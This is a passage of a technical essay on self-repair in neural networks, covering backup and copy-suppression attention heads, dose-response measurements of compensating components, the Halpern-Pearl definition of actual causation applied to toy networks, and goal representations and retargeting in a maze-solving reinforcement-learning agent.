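Attention heads can produce the same effect. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting, which they called copy suppression. The head is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for indirect objects. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream. The suppressing head reads this prediction, attends back to "Mary" earlier in the sentence, and lowers that token's logit. If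 the name movers are removed, there is no prediction for the head to read. McDougall's group tested this by replacing the name movers' contribution to the head's input with a baseline, and Gupta and colleagues report that the head then attended about equally to both names. It no longer lowers one name much more than the other, so the gap between their logits recovers.

To find such heads in other models, Gupta and colleagues used two tests that need only the parameters, and ran them on 2,048 tokens sampled from the vocabulary. The first was whether the head tends to attend to an earlier copy of the token the model is predicting. The second was whether, when the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among those the head lowers most. A head had to do well on both.

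### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta and colleagues then divided the repair in the naming task among these mechanisms. Let D be the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose and H the loss that reaches the output. Then

H = D − R − B − N

where R is the change in the contribution of the suppression heads, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the part due to normalisation. They call B the backup response, but it is really a remainder. It includes any anti-erasure in MLP neurons, and increases in some heads may hide decreases in others.

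In GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed, R was 0.32 logits and B was 0.51. The suppression heads had been lowering the score by only 0.41 logits, so little suppression was left to release. With twenty or more heads removed, B was at least twice R. Suppression can explain early repair in this model, but once an opposing head stops opposing the answer, it can add further repair only by supporting it.

For the Pythia models, the researchers adjusted the damage until each lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and measured the response on 2,000 new sentences. All values are in logits, rounded:

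| Model size | Contribution lost | Less suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

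Before the damage, the smallest model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, equal to a quarter of its score, and the largest had about 0.2, but the amount did not decline steadily across the sizes in between. The three smaller models recovered completely and overshot a little, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. At 1B and 1.4B, release contributed nothing and other heads produced almost all of the compensation. In the 1B model, a single head accounted for nearly all of the positive response. Even models trained alike thus repaired similar damage through different parts, so it is risky to assume that a mechanism found in one model applies to another.

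The weak total response of other heads in the large models may also understate how much they compensate. In the 12B model, it took 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive changes, and negative changes elsewhere may partly cancel these out. Freezing the heads still made the loss worse, so they were helping to preserve the answer despite the small total. Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether cancellation explains the decline with size.

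In low-precision tests, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in the OPT family.

### Was the opposition there all along?

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that compensate already oppose the primary component in the intact model, so an ablation releases this opposition and does not switch anything on. An ordinary ablation can't show whether they are right, because it only compares the model with and without the primary. They therefore varied the primary's signal by degrees.

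They gave four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, short statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the difference between the logits of words like "true" and words like "false", signed so that a positive score favoured the right answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the score, and these served as the primaries. Setting them to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the score.

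#### The dose axis

Suppose a primary neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is m = 3, and the contrast, partner minus original, is Δ = −4. The dose λ expresses any other activation v on a scale set by this pair:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Setting λ = 1 gives the normal activation, 5. Setting λ = 0 gives the midpoint, 3, which favours neither answer, and λ = −1 gives the partner's activation, 1.

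Every ordinary ablation falls somewhere on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose where. Zero ablation in this example is λ = −1.5, so it makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than a false statement does. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the statements are balanced, but it reached doses as large as 5.1 for individual pairs. Resample ablation with a mixture of true and false statements is about equally likely to leave the signal alone or reverse it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that earlier studies recorded this variation as noise. That is plausible, but Rushing and Nanda took their replacements from ordinary text, where most heads have no clear pair of opposite values.

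#### The law

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured what 81 later components contributed at each dose. Most were single neurons, and the others were smaller parts of attention heads and MLP layers. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, applying the same dosing rule to the primary in both runs, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the contribution E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they describe it by a straight line:

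E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the primary is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component depends on the primary. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the primary's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight, which offsets it.

A neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the primary is neutral, and it has almost no effect when the primary is reversed. Neutralising the primary therefore recovers 0.40 logits through this neuron, even though the neuron at most stops opposing the right answer. In all four models, the strongest counterweight still opposed the right answer at λ = 0, so it compensated for the primary without being another source of the verdict.

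At stronger doses, several counterweights did come to support the right answer, but only because the primary was by then pushing towards the wrong one and they were opposing the primary.

Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they say that these 68 follow the law, because they tested the slope of each line, not how well it fit the data. For two of the 68, the line explains less than a tenth of the variation. We also can't assume that the ratio of counterweights to relays is typical, because they chose only components whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood.

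The better evidence comes from doses of ½ and −½, which were tested after the lines had been fitted. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. The paper acknowledges that a gentle curve predicted these points more accurately, and the responses level off beyond λ = −1. The data support a gradual response over the normal range, though it may not be exactly linear.

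The slopes are also partly predictable from the parameters. Components whose input weights align better with the primary's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. We would expect this if training had built the dependence into the network before anyone intervened. However, alignment predicts only how the slopes rank, and can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

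#### GPT-2 small again

Ahmad and colleagues also tried the naming task in GPT-2 small, using a task and heads that other researchers had already chosen. Ahmad's team dosed two of the three name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven had reliable, roughly linear responses, and all seven were counterweights.

Of the seven heads, the copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. Five of the others were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13 that add up to only about −0.3. On this measure, most of the compensation in GPT-2 small comes from the copy-suppression head suppressing less.

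Two of the three remaining heads were backups whose slopes were indistinguishable from zero. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers dosed the copy-suppression head along with the name movers. This suggests that the third head had been receiving the name movers' signal largely through the copy-suppression head. The count of seven depends somewhat on the measure of contribution, since all ten heads pass under the convention the researchers used for the true-or-false task.

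#### Two estimates for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation played almost no role. Rescaling the stream can change how strongly a component opposes the output, but it can't make the component support the output instead, which happened at the stronger doses. They checked the most prominent opposing component in three of the models, and normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution.

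This is compatible with the 30% estimate. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which tends to shrink the stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped one meaningful value for another, which doesn't necessarily shrink it and can enlarge it at high doses. Ahmad and colleagues say their ceiling doesn't apply to deletions.

### Release or recruitment?

Backup heads contribute little in the intact model, which could be because two influences cancel. Suppose a head can find the right name independently, which is worth 0.4 logits, and the primary's output reduces its contribution by 0.4. The head then adds nothing in the intact model, although it depends on the primary the whole time. The small contribution also fits the rival view, suggested by the word "backup", that these heads lie dormant until the primary fails and then take over.

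The following values are invented to show the difference:

| Component | Intact (λ = 1) | Primary weakened (λ = 0.5) | Primary neutral (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing counterweight (own = 0, γ = −0.4) | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Silent counterweight (own = 0.4, γ = −0.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dormant head with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Comparing only the intact and neutral states gives a gain of 0.4 in every case. To distinguish a silent counterweight from a dormant head, a researcher has to weaken the primary slightly and see whether the head responds at once. The contribution at λ = 0 matters more in a search for a second copy of a goal. The opposing counterweight contributes nothing there, while the silent counterweight and the dormant head both supply the answer without the primary. "Release of opposition" describes the negative name movers well, but it describes a head that had no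 net effect to begin with less naturally.

The half-dose measurements in GPT-2 small favour a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues had kept 40 averages out of the fits, and only two of these missed the line by more than two standard errors, both for the copy-suppression head. The two backups with no measurable slope could still be dormant, because one of the three name movers was still working in this experiment. The original study removed all three, and a head that responds only when all of them are gone would have shown nothing here. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would contradict their account if it had almost no dependence on the primary in the intact model but became active after an ablation, and they have not ruled out such a component.

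A result from Gupta and colleagues also counts against the simplest version of release. In Pythia models, they removed the name-fetching heads' output from the input of selected later heads only. The suppression heads suppressed less, as expected. The backup heads hardly changed, or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the name-fetching heads were ablated completely. So under full ablation, the backups were responding to some other change in the network, not simply being released from the name-fetching heads' output.

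That something could still be a standing dependence that runs through other components, like the one Ahmad and colleagues found for the second negative name mover in GPT-2 small. The two groups also used different models and interventions. A natural next experiment would weaken all the name-fetching heads together in small steps and track the backup heads from the first step. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would be a good place to start, since one head does most of its name-fetching.

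Until someone does this, the dose law is much better supported for components that oppose the answer in the intact model than for backups. Ahmad and colleagues have tested it on one true-or-false question format and one naming task, each at a single token. They leave open whether it extends to longer answers.

### Why would training produce this?

Ordinary training never ablates a component and checks whether the network still performs well. So compensation is either a side effect of something that helps the intact network, or a response to damage that occurs during training.

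Dropout causes such damage by design, but McGrath and colleagues' Hydra study found compensation in a model trained without it. The model was also trained without stochastic depth and layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random, so compensation doesn't require those either.

Components might also fail in undamaged networks. A name mover could miss the right name in an unusual sentence, and training would then favour a later head that makes up for the error. This is a reasonable explanation for backups in particular, but there is little evidence for it. The experiments on mechanisms damage networks after training, so they cannot show what made a backup useful during training. A direct test would follow a network through training and look for backups that develop after their primaries and become active on the inputs where those primaries fail. This explanation is also less necessary if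 training preserves backups because they do ordinary work on other text, as some of the backup name movers do.

#### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which explains compensation as a side effect. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and many layers each reduce the remaining error rather than perform a fixed step in a long procedure. Suppose the stream contains a signal that a name has to be copied. The first head able to copy the name does so and also writes a signal that it has been copied, so later heads with the same ability do nothing. If a researcher ablates the first head, only the original signal remains in the stream, and a later head copies the name.

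As preliminary evidence, they added a head's output back into that same head's input and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less as they added more of its own output, which is what we would expect if the output included a signal that the job was done. But other heads contributed more, and some did a bit of both.

In a second experiment, the backups received the residual stream that the name movers read, and they began to copy names. This shows that the backups can respond to the same signal. But replacing their input also removes the effect of every head and MLP layer in between, so the experiment doesn't show which of them normally stops the backups from copying names.

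The hypothesis doesn't explain every case. The S-inhibition heads in the naming circuit depend on results that other heads have to compute first, so a later layer can't easily repeat their work. Another difficulty is that previous token and induction heads don't appear to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be too basic, or too complicated, for several layers to attempt in turn.

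Iterative inference can also be consistent with the dose law, because a later head that does less as the signal from an earlier one grows has a negative γ. The two accounts differ only if the later head stays inactive until the signal falls below some threshold.

#### Correcting an overshoot

Copy suppression needs its own explanation because a head that lowers the logit of the right answer seems wasteful. Gupta and colleagues propose that it corrects an overshoot. They converted the residual stream into logits after each layer and tracked the gap between the two names. In the four smaller Pythia models, the gap rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it was largest at the end. If larger models form the answer without overshooting, they need less suppression, so there is less of it to release after damage.

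Training checkpoints from four of these models fit this idea fairly well. Suppression and overshoot tended to develop together, and in some periods both stayed weak. But the researchers only observed the two, so one need not have caused the other. The overshoot also depends on what the right name is compared with. When the researchers compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name, the score peaked at the last layer in every model.

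Instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to be the source of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their dosing in versions of their four models from before that stage. The main counterweights still responded, in the same neurons, though usually less strongly because those models' verdicts were weaker.

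## Which part is the cause when either would suffice?

When researchers ablate a component, see the output change and conclude that the component caused the original output, they rely on the old idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the theory's later history. For Lewis, one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. He treated this dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, because a backup cause would sometimes have produced the effect anyway.

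Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed the dictator, yet the first plainly caused the death. Philosophers call this preemption, where one sufficient cause acts while another stands by. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act together, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it. Under the but-for test, neither the first assassin nor either rock is a cause, because the outcome would have been the same without that assassin or that rock.

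Lewis handled the case of the two assassins by looking for a chain of dependences. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Measuring an attention head's direct effect is similar, because the later components have already computed their outputs with the head active, so no backup can compensate for its removal.

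Chains don't solve every case. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock reaches the same spot, the breakage doesn't depend on Suzy's rock even in mid-flight, because Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. Chains can also count too many things as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and ducking saves the hiker's life, so by Lewis's theory the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Lewis thought people's judgements about overdetermination were too unclear to test a theory.

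### What single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited these problems. Its usual method is to change one component at a time and see whether the output changes, so it systematically misses redundant causes. In one of Mueller's examples, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Suppose either neuron alone brings the third to 0.95, and both together bring it to 0.99. Ablating one lowers the response by only 0.04, so a researcher who tries each in turn may conclude that neither matters.

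Mueller believes such redundancy is very common, partly because developers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. This evidence is rather indirect, because it shows that networks have spare capacity but not that two components do the same job on the same input.

Backup heads and the Hydra effect are cases of preemption, which Mueller expects to be easier to find than overdetermination. A researcher who already knows the primary component can remove it and see which others start to matter. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so the search may have to cover whole sets of components. Mueller also says that a simple ablation would find the primary and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, the ablation misses both, as nearly happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

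One could answer that missing a few causes is acceptable. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing causes would not be a random sample. Heimersheim and Nanda give another answer for backups: effects in a network come in degrees, so a redundant cause still shows up as a small effect. But researchers often discard every component whose effect falls below a cutoff, and Mueller points out that this makes the question yes-or-no again.

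Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects usually add together, as those of the three name movers do, so each component has some measurable effect. But when the network has to choose between actions, either of two components can be enough to decide the choice. Suppose everything else in a network leaves one action 1 logit behind its rival, and two heads each add 2 logits to that action. The action wins by 3 with both heads, wins by 1 with either head alone, and loses with neither. Each head's contribution would be visible in the logits but not in the choice of action.

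*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination is a practical difficulty for interpretability and not an objection in principle, because every science that looks for causes by intervening has to deal with it. That seems right for a small set of components, since researchers can try every combination. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. A group of ten has 1,024 subsets, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers who try every subset must still choose what to put in place of the missing activity, and in the 2026 paper the results of zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely for the same neurons.

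### Two toy networks

The difference between the two kinds of redundancy is easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. Each network has an input x, which is 0 or 1, two components, a and b, and an output y.

Parallel copies: a = x, b = x, y = max(a, b)

Silent backup: a = x, b = x(1 − a), y = a + b

In the first network, both components, a and b, copy the input x. In the second, b copies x only when a is 0. Both networks output 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary behaviour.

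Removing a component here means setting it to 0. This is also its value when x is 0, so zero ablation and patching from the other input have the same effect. Restoring a component means running the network on x = 0 but giving that component the value it has when x = 1.

| Experiment | y with parallel copies | y with a silent backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Run on x = 1** | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | 1 | 1 |
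| Remove b | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a, with b frozen | 1 | 0 |
| **Run on x = 0** | 0 | 0 |
| Restore a | 1 | 1 |
| Restore b | 1 | 0 |

Removing either component alone never changes the output in either network. With parallel copies, the remaining copy suffices. With a silent backup, removing a makes b = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so y = 0 + 1 = 1. Removing both components shows that the output depends on them jointly, but it gives the same result for both networks.

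Restoring finds both parallel copies, since either can raise y to 1 without the other. It misses the silent backup, b, because b is 0 on both inputs. Copying b's activity between undisturbed runs leaves its value unchanged and so can never show what b does.

If b is frozen at 0, removing a reduces the output to 0. The output stays at 1 when b is free to respond, and this difference is the backup's contribution. In the network with parallel copies, freezing b changes nothing because b was already at 1.

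These results qualify some common advice. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate, which gives an output if any of its inputs is on, and recommend restoring as the way to find them. They suggest thinking of backup heads in the same way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, develop the comparison with three kinds of gate:

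| Gate | What it needs | Removing one input at a time | Restoring one input at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Every input | Finds them all | Does not find them all |
| OR | Any one input | Does not find them all | Finds them all |
| ADDER | Each input adds its share | Finds them all | Finds them all |

Chen and colleagues therefore combine removing and restoring, and report that the OR gates they find in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. The toy network with parallel copies fits their analysis. The silent backup also looks like an OR gate, because y is at least 1 if either component is on. But restoring fails there, because b is off in the normal run. A method that relies on restoring should therefore be better at finding parallel copies than silent backups.

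Mueller recommends another experiment, forcing a high activation into a normally inactive component. Setting b to 1 when x is 0 raises y to 1, but a researcher would have to guess the value for b, since b is never 1 in an undisturbed run. The result would also show only that b can produce the output, not that it does so when a is missing.

Real backups can be harder to spot than b. In the toy network, slightly changing b changes y, which at least shows that b is connected to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a network can contain a backup that, while the primary is working, has the same activation as an irrelevant component, the same effect when removed, and the same influence on the output when slightly changed. Freezing does work on a real network, though. When the researchers removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and froze the heads they had identified as backups, the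 score dropped sharply.

### A definition of actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential account of causation that makes freezing part of the definition. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that fix the value of each variable from the others, which is already how a neural network works. Their definition is for actual causes, the causes of one particular event, and not for general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". They revised it once, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

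1. X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and a different value x′, such that the outcome fails when X is set to x′ and W is held at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so anything that passes that test is still a cause. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed W to be set to values it did not actually have, but Halpern's modification only allows W to be held at its actual values. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives.

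The definition also correctly counts the ducking, but not the boulder, as a cause of the hiker's survival. Without the boulder, the hiker lives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

For the toy networks, let x be 1, the outcome be y ≥ 1, and each component be 0 or 1. In the network with a silent backup, holding b at its actual value of 0 and changing a to 0 makes the output fall to 0. So a = 1 is an actual cause, even though removing a by itself doesn't change the outcome. The backup's value, b = 0, is not a cause, because changing it to 1 only raises y to 2. (If the outcome were y = 1, b = 0 would count as a cause, which is why the outcome is y ≥ 1.) b = 0 is not part of a larger cause either, because adding it to a = 1 breaks the third condition.

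When a and b are parallel copies, changing a to 0 leaves y at 1 whether or not b is held fixed, and the same holds for b when a is held fixed or not. So neither is an actual cause alone. Changing both brings y to 0, and no smaller change does, so the pair is the actual cause. Halpern calls each member of the pair part of a cause.

The second condition is more flexible than measuring a direct effect, which requires freezing every other component. The difference matters for components that work through others. Suppose we add a relay r to the silent backup:

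a = x, r = a, b = x(1 − a), y = r + b

The direct effect of removing a is zero, because freezing everything else holds r at 1. The total effect is also zero, because b takes over. The usual measure of self-repair, total effect minus direct effect, is therefore zero even though b has completely replaced a. If we freeze only b, removing a brings y to 0, so a qualifies as an actual cause.

This flexibility means that somebody has to decide which variables to freeze. Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though the problem is even harder under the earlier versions of the definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified definition to explain neural networks' predictions, partly because of this lower complexity and partly because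 it handles preemption better. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also builds on the modified definition, and the two main patterns in its artificial test cases are preemption and overdetermination.

### Control now and control after an intervention

An actual cause is a cause in the run that took place. Removing a component creates a different network, in which one equation has changed, and the causes in that network may be different. What controls a behaviour now and what would control it after an intervention are therefore separate questions. The toy networks show how far the answers can diverge, especially next to a third network that has no redundancy at all:

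| Network | What causes the output now | What causes it after removing a |
|---|---|---|
| No redundancy (y = a) | a | Nothing, since the output is gone |
| Silent backup | a | b |
| Parallel copies | a and b together | b |

Neither column can be inferred from the other. The top two networks have the same cause now but behave differently after the removal. The bottom two behave identically after the removal, although b was idle in one and already active in the other.

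A component can therefore be producing a behaviour even if the behaviour survives its ablation. Someone who wants to explain or monitor what a network is doing needs to know which components are causing its behaviour now, while someone who plans to delete part of it needs to know what would take over. This applies to pursuing a goal as much as to choosing a name.

The answer to either question can also change with the input, as it does for the backup name movers on ordinary text. Halpern notes that in the same model of the rock-throwing, Suzy's rock can arrive first in some circumstances and Billy's in others. A circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour over a range of inputs, so finding the actual cause on one prompt isn't enough.

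### Objections to the definition

Halpern argues only that this definition is useful and does not claim to have proved it correct. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, criticises the practice of adjusting definitions until they match people's intuitions about examples, since there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Beckers starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions, only the modified one fits this idea, which is a better argument for it than the examples are. Beckers nevertheless prefers another definition based on the same idea.

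Many people would say that each of two rocks that hit at the same time is a cause, not just part of one. The difference is mostly a matter of wording, since Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause". Keeping the terms separate is still useful when studying a network, because it shows whether the output needs both a and b or only one of them. If it needs both, each is a cause by itself, but if either is enough, only the pair is a cause.

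More seriously, the verdict depends on how we divide the situation into variables. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire in which lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and match together are the cause. If we add variables for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, holding "match alone" at its actual value of 0 makes the lightning a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength, because a model with such variables is meant for people who care how the fire started. In a neural network the equations are known exactly, but researchers still choose whether to study neurons, heads or whole layers. If a and b belong to one layer and we treat that layer as a single component, it passes the ordinary but-for test. A claim that some component is the cause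 should therefore specify the level of detail.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which other values a variable could have taken. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. Under the modified definition, Julie is the cause of Bob's death and Jane is not part of the cause, because Bob would have lived if Julie had given him nothing. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause. It is hard to see why Jane's role should depend on an option that Julie did not take.

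This affects networks too, because nothing specifies which alternative values an activation may take. If b in the silent backup could be −1, setting it to that value would reduce y to 0, and b's silence would count as a cause of the output. One remedy is to allow only values that a component takes on real inputs or in response to other ablations, which for b are 0 and 1.

Dyrkolbotn's own remedy is to require proof of preemption, so that a possible cause counts as a contributor unless something in the model shows that it was blocked. There is proof for the silent backup, because b is 0, but none for a head that visibly adds to a logit, even if another head adds enough to produce the result alone. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which two companies pollute a river and the larger one releases enough to kill the fish by itself. The modified definition makes only the larger company a cause,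 and Halpern suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame to deal with the smaller one. A simpler option for neural network researchers is to report how much each component contributed, as well as whether it was a cause.

Another objection is that two situations can have the same equations but seem to have different causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never added the poison. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as a bottle hit by two rocks at once shatters if either rock hits it, so the equations match. Yet most people would not say that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that equations alone can't settle what causes what, so he added information about what is normal. Poisoning coffee isn't normal, so we can set that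 possibility aside. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reply that normality is too vague to settle this, and that such puzzles usually come from leaving important variables out of the model. Their reply suits neural networks better, because nobody knows what a "normal" activation would be, while the missing variables are all available to add to the model.

The hardest case for studying self-repair is a variation on this story that Halpern also discusses, in which the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. If we keep the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. By the definition, then, the antidote caused the victim to survive, even though it also brought about the only danger it averted.

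The counterweights in language models have a similar structure, because some or all of their opposition to the right answer depends on the primary. In a toy version, the rest of the network already supplies the answer, a adds to it, and c cancels what a adds:

a = x, c = −a, y = x + a + c

When x is 1, y is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Removing a leaves y at 1, because c disappears too. If we freeze c at −1 and then remove a, y falls to 0, so a counts as an actual cause of the output even though the network would have produced the same output without a.

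Halpern again appeals to normality to answer the poison story. The test relies on a situation in which the assassin adds the poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story. But freezing a silent backup also creates a state the equations rule out, since b is never 0 when x is 1 and a is 0. Dyrkolbotn makes the same complaint about the rock-throwing example, where the model never has Billy miss when he throws and Suzy doesn't. If we reject the counterweight result because it depends on an impossible state, we seem to have to reject the silent-backup result too.

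So a drop in the output after freezing other components is not enough to show that one of them was a backup. Removing both components together distinguishes a backup from a counterweight. The network with a silent backup outputs 0 without a and b, while the network with a counterweight still outputs 1 without a and c.

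## Do networks that pursue goals hold them in several places?

The evidence on backup heads comes from language models choosing a single token. An agent takes many steps, so researchers can edit its activations and see whether it ends up somewhere else. They have done this with a few small agents that play games and with a language model that moves around a grid. They often find information about what an agent is heading for in several parts of its network. However, few of the experiments check whether one part takes over from another, so redundancy is mostly inferred.

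### The maze agent

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward, and rewarded it for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 block of squares in the top right corner, so going to the corner earned about as much reward as going to the cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it computes each move from a picture of the whole maze.

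Mini and colleagues studied this agent in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. Sometimes it goes to the cheese, and sometimes it heads for the corner. They looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner or near the decision square. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, even though the agent can't walk through walls.

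The agent therefore seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. This differs from redundancy, because an agent with two copies of one goal would still go to the cheese after losing either copy, while an agent with two goals might go to the corner once it loses track of the cheese.

To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, each a rough map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. This layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations. The researchers picked out by eye eleven channels with high values where the cheese was.

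They tested these channels with activation patching. In 200 mazes, they replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels do influence the agent, largely through the location of the cheese. The 40% is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the agent's move, because cheese in two different places can lie along the same route.

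Another measurement makes the channels look less specialised. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every free square. Patching the eleven channels with activations from another maze changed the probabilities by 1.26% when that maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, so about 70% of the effect remained even when the location matched. For eleven other channels, picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicted, though an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

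### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also tried retargeting, which means editing a goal representation so that the agent pursues something else. They set one activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to a high value at the position that corresponds to a chosen square. This changes one number out of 32,768, and the agent often walked to the chosen part of the maze, even past real cheese. To measure the effect in mazes without cheese, the researchers calculated

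P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of moves on the shortest path to the chosen square, and πᵢ is the probability that the agent makes the i-th of those moves. P is a typical probability of taking the right step, so it allows a comparison between long and short paths.

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a path of ten moves, with the same P at every move, that difference doubles the chance of walking straight to the square, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Both averages partly reflect the agent's existing tendency to move towards the top right, and squares far from that route were harder to target.

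Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits, which they did not find. That seems likely, but the edits could also have been weaker because a single high value doesn't reproduce the detailed pattern that real cheese produces in the eleven channels. The network's layers form a single sequence, so later layers receive all their information about the cheese through this one. Whatever the edits lacked must therefore be in that pattern or in the other 117 channels. Copying the eleven channels from a run with real cheese on the chosen square would help distinguish these possibilities.

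Whether the agent holds the cheese's location in several places therefore depends on whether one counts channels or layers. The location appears in at least eleven channels, but a single layer carries all the location information that can affect the agent's move.

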